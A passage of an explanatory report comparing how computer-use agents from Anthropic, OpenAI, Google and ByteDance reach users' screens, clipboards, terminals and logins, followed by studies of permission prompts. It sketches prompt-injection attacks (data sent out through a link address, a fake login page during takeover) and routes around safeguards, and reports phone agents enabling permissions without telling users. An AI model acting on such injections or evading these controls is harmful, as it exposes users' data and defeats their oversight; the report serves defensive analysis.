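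Claude can't click on web pages through screen control, but it can in the browser built into the Claude Desktop app. The user has to approve Claude's first action on each external site, and automatic checks review clicks and typing there in every permission mode. The built-in browser starts with a clean profile, without the user's saved logins, while the Claude in Chrome extension shares the logins in the user's own browser. The extension is therefore more useful for a revenue page behind a login, but hidden instructions on that page could do more damage.

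Anthropic's documents give different rules for trading platforms. The Claude Code documentation lists them as view only, while *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, a newer Anthropic help article, includes investment, trading and cryptocurrency apps among those blocked by default. The difference may reflect a change of policy or a difference between the products. Whichever rule applies, users of the Desktop app can block a trading app by adding it to the list of denied apps. The terminal version doesn't have this list yet.

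### What Claude sees, and how the user stops it

Hiding other apps gives Claude fewer windows to read and fewer places to click by mistake. In the spreadsheet example, Claude Code would hide a separate password manager before Claude started work. It might not hide a password form in a browser the user had approved, because approval covers the whole app, not a single window.

The terminal running the session stays visible so the user can follow what Claude is doing. Claude Code leaves this window out of its screenshots, which keeps prompts and other terminal output from feeding back into the model. This also makes it harder for Claude to find and answer its own approval prompt, though Anthropic does not give that as a reason.

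Claude Code also shrinks each screenshot before sending it to the model. On a 16-inch MacBook Pro, a 3456 × 2234 screenshot is reduced to roughly 1372 × 887, about a sixth as many pixels. Small labels may become unreadable, so Anthropic advises users to enlarge text in the app.

The user can press Escape anywhere to stop Claude's current action, but this doesn't undo earlier ones. Many dialogs treat Escape as "Cancel", so an attacker might want Claude to press it to dismiss a warning. Claude Code intercepts the key before it reaches the dialog. Ctrl+Alt+Delete on Windows is similar, except that the operating system reserves it.

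Claude Code also lets only one session use the computer at a time. The first session keeps control until the user exits it, even if its task has finished, and a second session that tries to use the computer gets an error. This prevents two Claude sessions from interfering with each other's clicks, but it presumably doesn't stop Codex or another company's agent from controlling the same Mac at the same time.

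Hiding windows makes it hard for the user to keep working. On macOS 15 and later, the Claude Desktop app avoids this by working in background windows by default. According to Anthropic, Claude then doesn't take over the pointer or keyboard and "generally waits" if the user is typing. The first time in each session that a task needs the full screen, Claude has to ask.

Background work should make it less likely that Claude's text ends up in the user's password field, but "generally" does not guarantee it. The same help article warns that Claude can see "any information visible on your screen" and tells users to close sensitive files first. Anthropic can keep Claude from seeing some windows, but a careful user should assume Claude might see anything left open.

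### Codex: permanent approval, but no terminals

Codex is OpenAI's coding agent. The June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Computer Use* describes Codex's computer-use feature for Macs. At launch, OpenAI did not offer the feature in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom or Switzerland. The user installs a plugin and grants the same two macOS permissions that Claude needs. The user can then have Codex use a particular app by mentioning it in a request, for example `@Chrome`.

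A user who mentions an app designates it in Yee's sense, but OpenAI describes approval as a separate step. Codex asks for permission before using each app and may ask again before sensitive or disruptive actions.

The user can also choose "Always allow", which lets Codex use that app in future tasks without asking, until the user removes the app from a list in Codex's settings. People who use the same app every day then see many fewer prompts, but the permission also covers later, unrelated tasks, as a permanent grant from a Linux portal does. Claude's app approvals end with the session, which reduces this risk but interrupts the user more often.

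Codex has firmer rules about a few things that could undo its other limits:

- It can't use screen control on terminal apps.
- It can't control the Codex app itself.
- It can't authenticate as an administrator or approve the Mac's security and privacy prompts.

OpenAI explains that Codex could bypass its own security policies by controlling a terminal or itself. The last rule should also stop Codex from approving its own request for more access to the Mac.

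Codex's rule on terminals is stricter than Claude's, because Codex can't even click in one. But OpenAI's wording doesn't mention code editors, and many editors contain a terminal. If Codex treats such an editor as an ordinary app, it could type a command there. Anthropic prevents this in Claude by applying the same rule to editors and terminals.

Codex has more freedom in browsers. It can click and type on pages where the user is logged in, and OpenAI warns that a site may treat these actions as the user's own. A button that secretly changes the clipboard, like the one used against Atlas, could therefore work against Codex too. OpenAI recommends giving Codex a different browser so that the user can keep using their own. This could also keep Codex away from the user's logins if the second browser has none.

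Codex can interact with the "clipboard state in the target app". Mac apps normally share one clipboard, so this doesn't mean that each app has its own. OpenAI also tells users to cancel a task if Codex starts working in the wrong window, so it evidently doesn't expect the app list to prevent all misdirected input.

### Gemini on the Mac

Google added computer use to its Gemini app for Mac on 19 November 2026. Friedman (2026) introduces it in *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac* as a way to automate repetitive tasks across apps and websites. Before the launch, 9to5Google reported that Gemini would use the Mac's screen access and accessibility features, as Claude and Codex do.

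Most of the public detail about Gemini's permissions comes from a news report, *AI Autonomy Test as Gemini Gains Mac Control* (Cross, 2026). Gemini works in a background window with a live preview, and the user can pause or stop it. The user selects which apps it may use and confirms sensitive operations. As with Codex, "Always allow" carries over to later tasks. The agent still works with the user's own apps and files, so the background window, which Cross calls "isolated", does not isolate it as a virtual machine would.

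Cross also reports warnings in Google's documentation that Gemini can read one-time login codes in messaging and desktop apps, and that hidden instructions in one app could make it act in another. Google considers code editors and developer tools riskier because an agent could use them to run shell commands or change files. The report doesn't mention a fixed rule against typing into them, so the user's choice of apps may be the main protection.

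The app's Speak to Window feature shows how text can end up in the wrong window without an attack. The user talks to Gemini, which then puts its response into another app. If the user switches windows before the response is ready, Gemini uses the window that is active when it finishes, according to Google's *Use the Gemini app on Mac*. Someone who dictates a figure for a spreadsheet and then clicks on Terminal could find the figure on the command line. Google describes this as a way to work across windows, and it may be convenient for moving text between documents. Gemini may direct its typing differently during computer use.

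### How one allowed app affects another

An agent's actions in an approved app can affect apps the user hasn't approved. Anthropic gives the example of a user who has approved an email app but not Chrome. Claude can still click a link in an email, and Chrome may open it. Anthropic can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window but can't stop the page from opening.

An attacker could use this to steal data. A web address can include extra text, which the browser sends to the site when it opens the page. Hidden instructions could lead the agent to put the revenue figure into the address of a link in a spreadsheet cell, then click the link. The attacker's server would receive the figure even if the agent never saw the browser. This attack is an inference from Anthropic's example, not an incident the company reports.

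Files are another route, as with the altered build script in the Windows example. Anthropic warns in general terms that Claude may affect a denied app through an allowed one.

The clipboard connects apps too. If the user approves a spreadsheet and a chat app, the agent can copy salary data from the spreadsheet and paste it into the chat. The user may have had good reason to approve each app without wanting data to pass between them. The clipboard can also give the agent data from an app the user never approved, such as a password manager, if the user has just copied something from it.

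Blocking the clipboard would prevent the last of these problems more reliably than the others. An agent that can read the salaries on the screen can type them into the chat without copying anything, because the screenshot has already put them in the model's context.

The number of such routes grows faster than the number of apps. If an agent can read from and write to *n* apps, it can carry data along *n*(*n* − 1) one-way routes. A user who approves two apps allows 2 routes, and one who approves five allows 20. Claude's view-only rule for browsers removes some of these routes. Using screen control, Claude can carry the figure from the web page to the spreadsheet but can't type the spreadsheet's contents into the page, though its separate browser tools can reopen that route.

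None of the three companies describes a setting that lets the user approve the direction of a transfer. In Qubes OS, an administrator can write a clipboard policy for transfers between particular qubes. A comparable rule for an agent might let it read the web page and write to the spreadsheet, but not the reverse. That rule would be harder to enforce than a clipboard policy, because a model can summarise or reword what it has read, so the product can't just look for identical text.

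### Who enforces the list

Anthropic trains Claude to avoid trading stocks and entering sensitive data, but tells users not to treat this training as a substitute for blocking sensitive apps. A blocklist should work even if hidden instructions cause the model to try to open a blocked app, because Claude Desktop automatically denies the request.

The list is therefore a real control, but it is part of the same product that holds the broad system permissions. If a bug in the product lets the wrong click through, macOS may treat it as just another action by a program the user has already allowed to control other apps. Anthropic also scans for signs of prompt injection, but warns that no safeguards are perfect.

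The terminal version of Claude Code has a further weakness. Anthropic advises users who have trouble with screen access to check that the terminal app has the Screen Recording permission. The permission thus appears to belong to the terminal, so a shell command might capture windows that Claude Code's own rules would leave out. Anthropic describes its sandbox for shell commands as isolating files and network access, which would not necessarily prevent this.

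OpenAI's Codex also has separate approval and sandbox settings for shell commands, so a user who refuses it access to an app on the screen hasn't necessarily stopped it from reading that app's files.

Mac users could add a second safeguard with macOS 27.3 by allowing the same few apps in System Settings that they allow in the agent's own prompts. If the new setting works as Apple describes, macOS would block the agent from controlling any other app even if the agent's product failed to. The user would have to update both lists whenever a task needed a new app. If Claude Code runs in a terminal, the macOS limit might also apply to other tools the user starts there.

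### Convenience without a sandbox

Anthropic states that there is "no sandbox between Claude and your applications", so if Claude deletes a row from the wrong spreadsheet, the user's real file changes. If Claude were working on a copy of the file in a virtual machine, the user could throw the copy away.

In return, Claude can work with programs and files as the user has set them up. Nobody has to install a second copy of the spreadsheet program or log the agent in to an internal dashboard. The agent can also operate software that has only a graphical interface, such as a hardware control panel or a design tool. A developer can have Claude build a Mac app, click every button in it and fix what breaks in one session.

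That last case suits an unsandboxed agent best, because a new app under test may contain nothing private. A mail program or a browser with the user's logins is much riskier, but letting the agent work in these apps also saves the most setup. Anthropic advises against giving Claude access to banking, healthcare or government apps, and against using it to manage legal documents. Users who follow this advice have to do a fair amount of ordinary office work without the agent.

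For the spreadsheet task, the user gains little from giving an agent the whole desktop. A connector or access to one file would be faster and expose less. Screen control is easier to justify if the spreadsheet program supports neither. In that case, the user can close other sensitive windows, approve only that program and end the session afterwards.

The table lists the answers to the four questions for each product when the agent uses the screen. "Probably" marks an inference. The other answers come from the companies' documentation or, for Gemini, from Cross.

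| Question | Claude | Codex | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it read the keystrokes of the password? | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
| Can it see the password window? | Yes, if it belongs to an approved app; Anthropic warns that other visible information may also appear | Only if it belongs to an approved app | Probably only if it belongs to an approved app |
| Can it read the clipboard? | With extra permission; probably also by pasting into an app under full control | Yes, in an approved app | Probably, by pasting into an approved app |
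| Can it get text into the terminal? | It can't type there, but it could probably paste from a menu if the user approves the terminal | Not in a terminal app; probably in a terminal inside an approved code editor | Probably, if the user approves the terminal |

The first row is based on two facts. None of the products describes a tool for recording the user's typing, and the Mac protects password fields with secure input. Neither fact rules out a key recorder started by an unrestricted shell command on Windows, where Claude also runs.

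## Agents with a display of their own on phones and in the cloud

An agent can operate apps without sharing the user's screen. On some Android phones, Google's Gemini works in a second, virtual window while the user does something else. Other agents work on a computer in the cloud or in a virtual machine on the user's own computer. Like a separate Windows session or a Qubes OS virtual machine, these setups are meant to keep the user's keystrokes and clipboard out of the agent's reach. But the agent may need the user's logins and files, which someone has to transfer to its environment.

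### A virtual window on an Android phone

Google announced app automation for the Pixel 10 and Samsung Galaxy S26 phones in February 2026, starting with food, grocery and taxi apps in the United States and Korea. According to Google's *Let Gemini handle your multi-step daily tasks on Android* (2026), Gemini runs the app in a "secure, virtual window on your phone" and can't reach the rest of the device.

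Suppose a user asks Gemini to order groceries, then opens a banking app and types a password. Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* describes how such a task proceeds:

1. Gemini checks whether it can do the job through a direct connection to the service, and uses the screen only if it can't.
2. The first time, the user lets the Google app read and operate other apps' screens. The choices are "Always allow", "Ask every time" and "Do not allow".
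3. Gemini may show a plan for the user to confirm.
4. It opens the grocery app in the virtual window and fills the cart.
5. The user can tap "View progress" to watch live, take control, or stop the task.
6. Gemini leaves the final step, placing the order, to the user.

The banking app is on the phone's main display, so it should not appear in Gemini's screenshots. The user's typing goes to the banking app and Gemini's taps go to the grocery app, so neither should interfere with the other.

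This closely matches Computer Control, a framework that Android Authority found in test versions of Android (*Android’s new Computer Control feature shows the Rabbit R1 was ahead of*, 2025). It builds on a service that Android already used to stream apps to other devices. Each session has a virtual display for the app and virtual input devices that send it touches and keystrokes. The user watches on a second display that mirrors the first, and Android translates the user's taps between the two. Without the second display, resizing the view could make the app restart mid-task. The phone must be unlocked when a session begins, but the agent can ask for the session to continue after the phone locks.

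An earlier Google prototype recorded the phone's real screen and sent taps through the accessibility interface. It occupied the phone while it worked, and an incoming call or notification could interrupt it.

Android's rules, set out in Google's *VirtualDeviceManager*, allow only the phone's current assistant app to use Computer Control, and only if it is on a list of approved agents. The app it operates must be on a second list and not on a list of forbidden apps, and the user must have agreed to let that agent operate it. Phone makers can tighten these lists but not loosen them. A user therefore can't let Gemini operate an unlisted app, whereas a Mac user can select any app.

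Android Authority notes that the framework can also stop an agent from opening apps other than the one it is automating. That would prevent a problem Anthropic warns about on the desktop, where a link in an approved app opens an unapproved one.

Google doesn't specify whether Gemini shares the phone's clipboard. Kiryanov, in *Set the host clipboard only for DEVICE_ID_DEFAULT device*, quotes an Android rule that each virtual device must have a separate clipboard or none. But Google's sample code includes a switch for sharing the clipboard between the phone and a virtual device. A separate clipboard would fit Google's promise to keep Gemini away from the rest of the phone.

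### What the virtual window leaves exposed

The virtual window separates Gemini from the user's screen, but the app inside it is still the user's own and uses the user's account. If the user never completes the grocery order, the items may stay in the cart. Google warns that instructions hidden in an app could lead Gemini to place an order, change the delivery address or send messages through the app's chat. All of these can happen inside the window.

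The images also leave the phone. 9to5Google's *Gemini automation on Pixel 10, S26 can book rides and place orders* reports that activity on the virtual screen is processed in the cloud. Google (2026) warns in its Gemini privacy guide that screenshots can include anything visible in the app. If the "Keep activity" setting is on, trained reviewers look at screenshots, and Google uses the images to improve its services.

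Gemini may pause and ask the user to take control to sign in, enter a password or pay. Google tells users to type such details into the app and never into the chat. It doesn't specify on its help page whether Gemini stops taking screenshots while the user has control. Unlike a password, a card number or delivery address usually stays readable on the screen.

The pause depends on Gemini detecting a sensitive step. Google says that Gemini "may" pause for passwords and "aims to" ask before sending messages, and Google holds the user responsible for mistakes such as unwanted purchases. The app lists are more reliable because Android can enforce them whatever the model does.

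According to Google's *Android’s Agentic Future*, a notification that the user can't dismiss stays at the top of the screen while Gemini works. This notification should be easier to notice than the macOS indicator, which never goes away for some users. Google also plans a history of which assistants were active and which apps they used in the past 24 hours.

### The Doubao phone

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, had earlier put an agent with much broader rights on a phone. It developed the Doubao phone assistant with ZTE, whose Nubia M153 phone went on sale to developers and industry professionals on 1 December 2025 for 3,499 yuan (about $495). Yicai Global's *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent* reports that the assistant held INJECT_EVENTS, a permission that phone makers usually reserve for their own system components.

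The assistant's system-level rights let it read the screen and tap in any app without the app's cooperation. *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026) explains that apps could not distinguish its taps from a person's. The INJECT_EVENTS permission isn't restricted to one app or window, so ByteDance's own software had to set the limits that Android's app lists set for Gemini.

ByteDance said it used the permission only with the user's explicit consent. Its privacy white paper, translated in Phala's *Doubao Phone* (2025), lists six kinds of high-risk operation that need a second confirmation, including financial transactions and changes to permissions. These rules could stop many mistakes, but only if the assistant classifies each operation correctly.

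The assistant uploaded an image of the screen to the cloud for each step of a task that needed planning. An industry expert cited by Sacks said the servers neither stored the images nor used them for training. But users were alarmed by a video in which someone's bank balance appeared on other devices logged in to the same Doubao account.

Other Chinese phone agents besides Doubao also had wide access. A research institute tested six phones and found that their agents switched on accessibility permissions without notifying the user. These permissions let the agents read bank card passwords and chat logs. Some agents turned the permissions off after the task, but others left them on after booking a taxi.

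### App makers say no

Within days of the launch, users reported that WeChat, China's dominant messaging and payment app, closed when the assistant operated it. WeChat said it had taken no specific action and that its existing security controls might have responded to the assistant. The shopping app Taobao and the payment app Alipay also blocked the assistant. Banks objected that they could not tell an agent's actions from a customer's, which would make fraud harder to detect. By 19 December, ByteDance had restricted the assistant in finance, rewards and gaming, according to Singapore Polytechnic's *Why ByteDance's AI Phone Hit a Wall* (2025).

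ByteDance tried a different approach with the consumer version in September 2026. Its Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP) lets an app's developer refuse all automation or only certain operations. 凤凰网科技's *豆包手机助手推出GUI合作协议 支持第三方应用自主选择* (2026) lists screenshots, simulated input and changes to content as operations developers can restrict separately. A bank could in principle let the agent read a page but not tap on it.

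For the first 30 days, the assistant operated only the phone's built-in apps, ByteDance's apps and apps whose developers had agreed. After that, it could gradually expand to any app whose developer had not refused. Under Android's rules, by contrast, Gemini can operate an app only once it is on the approved list.

By mid-October, 151 apps had rejected the Doubao phone. Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone* (2026) reports that 65 are linked to Tencent, 23 to Alibaba, 14 to Kuaishou and 11 to Meituan, so four companies account for about three-quarters of the list. Two large banks and the three biggest telecoms operators also refused, as did the AI apps DeepSeek and Kimi. The list doesn't include reasons. Security is an obvious reason for a bank to refuse, but companies that compete with ByteDance also have a commercial reason to keep its agent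 out.

After 14 September, owners of the first phone, the M153, could no longer have the assistant order taxis or meals, a function they had paid for, according to *豆包手机，先踩了一脚刹车* (闫, 2026). The article quotes two Chinese legal scholars who think the choice should belong to the user. Ge Jiangqiu of Fudan University argues that the agent only assists or acts for the user, so the legal effect of its actions falls on the user. Zhai Wei, a competition lawyer, argues that the law does not require the app's permission for access.

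央视新闻's *AI手机一句话办事 为何被各大应用说“不”？* (2026), a report by China's state broadcaster, sets out the app makers' side. Nobody has settled who is liable if an agent leaks private data or someone plants malicious code in it. The report compares SAEP to the "robots" protocol, with which websites tell search engines what they may collect. Both work only if the software that reads the declaration obeys it. SAEP therefore offers no protection against a hijacked agent that ignores the declaration, so app makers still have reason to run their own checks.

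Those checks can also affect people who aren't using the agent. In late September, owners of the new phone reported that the Tencent game Honor of Kings had logged them out with a warning about their device. Doubao said its assistant had done nothing in Tencent's games, and the cause is still unconfirmed.

### Chinese rules for phones with agents

Industry contacts whom Sacks met in Beijing said that regulators at first watched how the phone fared. The China Software Industry Association (中国软件行业协会) had already published *智能体行为安全要求* (2025), a set of security requirements for agents' actions, in October 2025, before the launch. Seven national standards on how agents connect to each other and to tools followed in June 2026, according to 周's *依托标准牵引智能体技术创新* (2026).

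On 6 November 2026, China's industry ministry issued a notice on phones, tablets and wearable devices with preinstalled agents. According to the Xinhua report *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (周, 2026), the notice calls for app developers to declare whether they consent to agents using their apps. This resembles the idea behind SAEP. Companies that add or change an agent through an online update must first prepare a plan, have experts assess it and seek comments.

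According to 每日经济新闻's *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026), AI agent devices must pass checks on how the agent works with the hardware and undergo a fraud risk assessment before they can connect to the network. Manufacturers have to report major changes, and each agent should have a unique identity code.

An identity code could address the banks' complaint if the agent presented it whenever it acted. But a simulated tap carries no code unless the phone's software adds one, and the app would then have to check it. The notice also deals mainly with device approval rather than with limiting what an agent can do once a user has allowed it into an app.

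### Typing a password into the agent's browser

A cloud agent works on a remote computer instead of the user's own device. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, launched in July 2025, had a virtual computer with a terminal, a text-only browser and a browser that it operated by sight. Gemini now has a remote browser for websites and a remote computer for running code.

Both companies let the user take over the browser. If the revenue figure is behind a login, the process goes roughly like this:

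1. The agent reaches the login page and asks the user to take control.
2. The user types the password. The keystrokes travel over the internet to the remote browser, which sends the password to the site.
3. The site accepts it and returns a cookie, a piece of data that identifies the browser as signed in.
4. The user hands control back.
5. The agent takes a new screenshot and sees the revenue page.

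OpenAI promised at launch that it would not collect or store what users typed while they had control, and said the model didn't need to see passwords. The remote browser still has to receive the password to pass it on, so the user relies on OpenAI to keep that promise.

Keeping the password from the model also gives only limited protection. Once the site has issued the cookie, the agent can do most of what the user can do there, except where the site asks for the password again. Anything visible on the page when the user hands back control, such as an account number or an unread message, can appear in the agent's next screenshot.

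Google says the data Gemini processes from its remote browser includes cookies with login information, and it keeps the browser's data partly to make later chats easier. A login for one task can therefore carry over to the next, much like a restore token on Linux. Users can sign out of every site at once by deleting the remote browser's data. Someone who deletes only their Gemini activity history stays signed in, and may wrongly think they have ended the agent's access.

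An attacker could exploit the handover. Hidden instructions might send the agent to a fake login page, where it would ask the user to take control as usual. On the user's own computer, a password manager would normally refuse to fill in the password because the web address was wrong. It can't check the address in a remote browser that reaches the user only as a picture, so the user may copy and paste the password by hand. This would leave the password on the user's clipboard and send it to the attacker. The risk is an inference from how takeover works, not a reported incident, but it is a reason to check the remote browser's address bar before entering a password.

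### Windows 365 for Agents and Cowork's virtual machine

Windows 365 for Agents, which is meant for companies, gives each agent a Cloud PC, a Windows computer in Microsoft's cloud that the company's administrators manage through Intune. Microsoft describes the Cloud PC as fully separate from the user's machine, so that a compromise affects only a "disposable" cloud instance. The service was generally available by June 2026, and Microsoft planned to extend MXC policies to it.

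An administrator can replace a compromised Cloud PC with a clean one, but that doesn't recall an email the agent has sent or restore a record it has deleted from the company's database. The separate PC protects the employee's laptop, but the whole customer database is still exposed if the agent's account can access it.

In Claude Cowork, Claude runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer and works on files in folders the user has connected. The code can't see the user's windows or read the clipboard, but it can change the connected files. The file-upload attack on Cowork worked without escaping the virtual machine because the files the attacker wanted were already inside it.

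When Claude uses screen control in Cowork, it works outside the virtual machine, in the user's real apps, under the approvals described earlier. A user who wants the protection of the virtual machine has to leave computer use off or refuse Claude's requests for apps.

### What has to cross

An agent with a separate computer starts without the user's logins and open files. For the spreadsheet task, the user might have to sign the agent in to the site with the figure, then give it the spreadsheet through a connected folder or a second login. Each of these is a new grant with its own scope and duration:

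- **A login** usually covers the whole account, though the task needs one page. It lasts until the site ends the session or somebody signs out.
- **A connected folder** exposes every file in it and lets the agent send back altered ones.
- **Copied text** is the narrowest, because the agent receives only what the user pastes. But the user can paste the wrong thing, such as a password still on the clipboard.

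The agent's results also have to get back to the user. This carries the same risk as copying text out of a Qubes virtual machine, because a command planted in the results can still end up in the user's terminal.

In the table, the password, clipboard and terminal belong to the user's own device. The answers for Doubao assume that the app has not refused automation. "Probably" and "possibly" mark inferences.

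| Design | Can it read the keystrokes of the password? | Can it see the password window? | Can it read the clipboard? | Can it get text into the terminal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini in a virtual window | No | No, unless the password is for the app it is operating | Probably not | Only if the terminal app is on Android's list and the user agrees |
| Doubao phone assistant | Possibly, from images of the on-screen keyboard | Yes | Probably, by pasting | Yes |
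| Cloud browser or computer | No, but its browser receives what the user types during takeover | No | Only what the user pastes into it | No, but it may have a terminal of its own |
| Windows 365 for Agents | No | No | Probably only the Cloud PC's own | No, but it can open one on the Cloud PC |
| Cowork's virtual machine, without screen control | No | No | No | Not directly, but connected folders can carry scripts |

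Apart from Doubao, these designs do well on all four questions, and the remaining danger comes mostly from the accounts the agent is signed in to. If the user signs the cloud browser in to their email, hidden instructions can make the agent forward messages or reset passwords on other sites, just as they could on the user's laptop. The user may take longer to notice, because nothing moves on their own screen.

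Where the service supports it, the user could narrow the agent's access by creating a separate account for it, sharing the one spreadsheet with that account and giving it read-only access to the revenue page. The cloud computer would then hold none of the user's logins. Gemini's virtual window doesn't offer this choice for an app that is already signed in, because it runs the user's copy of the app under the user's account.

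## How people answer permission prompts, and what could replace them

A Wayland dialog, an app approval in Codex and a login page in a cloud browser all leave a decision to the user, so they protect the user only if the user decides well. For more than a decade, researchers have studied how people answer such prompts on phones, and more recently how they answer them when using AI agents. People often approve access that the task doesn't need, and some developers now try to ask less often or let software decide.

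### What phone users noticed and understood

In 2011, Android listed an application's permissions on the last page before installation. The user could accept all of them or cancel. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users and watched 25 others install applications on their own phones in a laboratory. In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an application. The laboratory study gave almost the same result: of 24 people who had installed an application before, four looked at the permissions, ten knew about the list but didn't look, and ten had never noticed it. Three of those who didn't look said they used to.

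The survey also tested whether people understood the permissions. Only eight of 302 people answered all three of their questions correctly. To count as correct, an answer had to include every correct option and no wrong ones, and about half the answers included at least one correct option. Android's headings probably caused some of the errors. Android listed the permission to make phone calls under "Services that cost you money", and almost as many people thought the permission allowed credit card charges as knew it allowed calls.

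*Android Permissions Remystified* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2015) studied what applications did after installation. The researchers gave 36 people modified phones to use for a week, then showed them screenshots taken when an application had requested something sensitive, such as their location or text messages. Participants would have blocked 35% of 423 such requests, and 30 of the 36 would have blocked at least one. A common objection was that the application didn't need the data for what it was doing.

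People can therefore have clear preferences when they see a specific request and have time to think. But asking every time would have been impractical, because applications requested these sensitive permissions about 213 times an hour per person. Wijesekera and colleagues also advised against asking only the first time, because someone might approve a request that makes sense at that moment without realising that the application will keep using the permission in other situations. Lasting grants of screen and clipboard access have the same weakness.

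### How people grant permissions to agents

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary assistant that shared their data with services such as travel booking. A quarter of the permission questions included data the task didn't need, and 97% of participants shared more than necessary at least once. They shared unnecessary data about 78% of the time when they mistakenly thought the task needed it, and about 38% of the time even when they correctly judged that it didn't. They were more careful with identity documents, and sometimes withheld passport details that a task needed.

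In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) compared three ways to supervise an agent. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, oversaw a simulated day in which the agent attempted 18 actions. Seven of these actions went beyond the user's request, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

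- One group decided on every action and blocked 60% of the unrequested ones.
- In the second group, a model approved eight routine actions and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven unrequested ones. This group blocked 54% of those.
- The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. It blocked only 40%.

The third group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, so its participants still had to make most decisions themselves. They approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group that decided on everything. Perhaps writing the rules made them trust the actions they were still asked about, but the experiment couldn't isolate the cause. Yan also added some participants to this group later without random assignment, and its difference from the second group was not statistically reliable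 after correction for multiple comparisons.

The wording of a prompt also matters. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in deployed agents show only a raw command on a single line. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give an example where even an accurate prompt hides the problem. A user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary.

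Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four prompts:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
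| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People who saw more information approved fewer unsafe requests. The extra benefit of the summary is uncertain, because the range of estimates includes zero. Reading 50 prompts a day carefully, at 33 seconds each, would also take almost 28 minutes. Outside an experiment, far fewer than half of requests would be unsafe, so people would have less reason to stay alert.

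### What Anthropic counted in Claude Code

Anthropic has published several figures on prompts in Claude Code, which mainly concern shell commands, file changes and network access. The later figures come from *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and the sandboxing figure comes from *Beyond permission prompts*.

| Result | What Anthropic counted |
|---|---|
| Users approved about 93% | Permission prompts in Claude Code's usage data, as Anthropic reported in its post on containment |
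| Users approved 97% | Permission prompts in Claude Code, in a later report from August 2026 |
| Users rejected 39% | Plans that Claude presented for approval |
| Sandboxing cut prompts by 84% | Permission prompts in Anthropic's own internal use |
| Testers caught 13.6% | Dangerous commands, one shown to each of 1,053 paid testers |

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most of the commands are probably harmless. In a better test of carelessness, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They may have been less careful than usual because the test environment put none of their own files at risk. Anthropic was also arguing for a feature that replaces most prompts.

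Many users avoid some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had created a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of them, and uninformative prompts in 31. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. These counts cover only reported problems, so they don't show how often automatic approval causes harm.

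The sandbox reduces the number of prompts by setting limits in advance. Claude can change files in the working folder and contact approved servers without asking, and the operating system blocks everything else unless the user allows it.

### From shell commands to the screen and clipboard

These figures only partly apply to desktop permissions. A shell prompt shows the command, which an experienced developer can often judge, but a request for lasting access to the clipboard or screen can't show what the agent will read later.

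On the other hand, agents usually ask for these permissions less often. Claude Code asks once per app in a session, not before every click, so users may pay more attention to these prompts than to repeated requests to run shell commands. But a careless approval also exposes more, because it covers the app for the rest of the session.

The 84% reduction from Claude Code's sandbox is even harder to apply to a shared desktop. The sandbox works because a project folder has a clear boundary, which a shared desktop lacks. The nearest equivalent is a separate session or virtual machine.

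The studies of personal data are more relevant here. In Yan's experiment, 35% of participants who decided on every action let the agent read private messages that the task didn't require. Bolton's habit of accepting Wayland dialogs without checking them suggests that people also tire of screen and input requests. But none of these studies measured how often people approve an agent's request to access the screen or clipboard.

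### How many malicious requests get through in a year

Suppose an agent makes 50 requests every day, one in 1,000 is malicious, and the user approves 93% whatever the request is:

- 50 × 365 = 18,250 requests a year
- 18,250 × 0.001 = 18.25 malicious requests
- 18.25 × 0.93 ≈ 17 malicious requests approved

With five requests a day and the same proportion of malicious ones, the user approves about 1.7 malicious requests a year on average. If the requests are independent, the chance of approving at least one malicious request during the year is still about 82%.

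This tenfold improvement depends on malicious requests becoming rarer along with harmless ones. If a filter removes only harmless requests, the user still sees all 18 malicious ones among the five requests a day, and still approves 17 of them.

| Requests a day | Share that is malicious | Malicious requests a year | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 1,000 | 18.25 | 17.0 |
| 5 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
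| 5 | 1 in 100 | 18.25 | 17.0 |

Fewer prompts might also make the user more attentive. If the user caught 17% of malicious requests, as Anthropic's testers did early in a session, about 15 of the 18 would still get through. A sandbox therefore helps most when the actions it allows without asking can't do serious harm, even if they're malicious.

### Setting the grants before the agent reads anything

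CaMeL, a system from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, works out the agent's actions from the user's request before the agent reads any untrusted content. It does this by dividing the work between two models. In the spreadsheet example, it would work like this:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program: fetch the page, extract the revenue figure, write it to cell B2.
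2. Ordinary software runs the program one step at a time.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the page and returns the figure.
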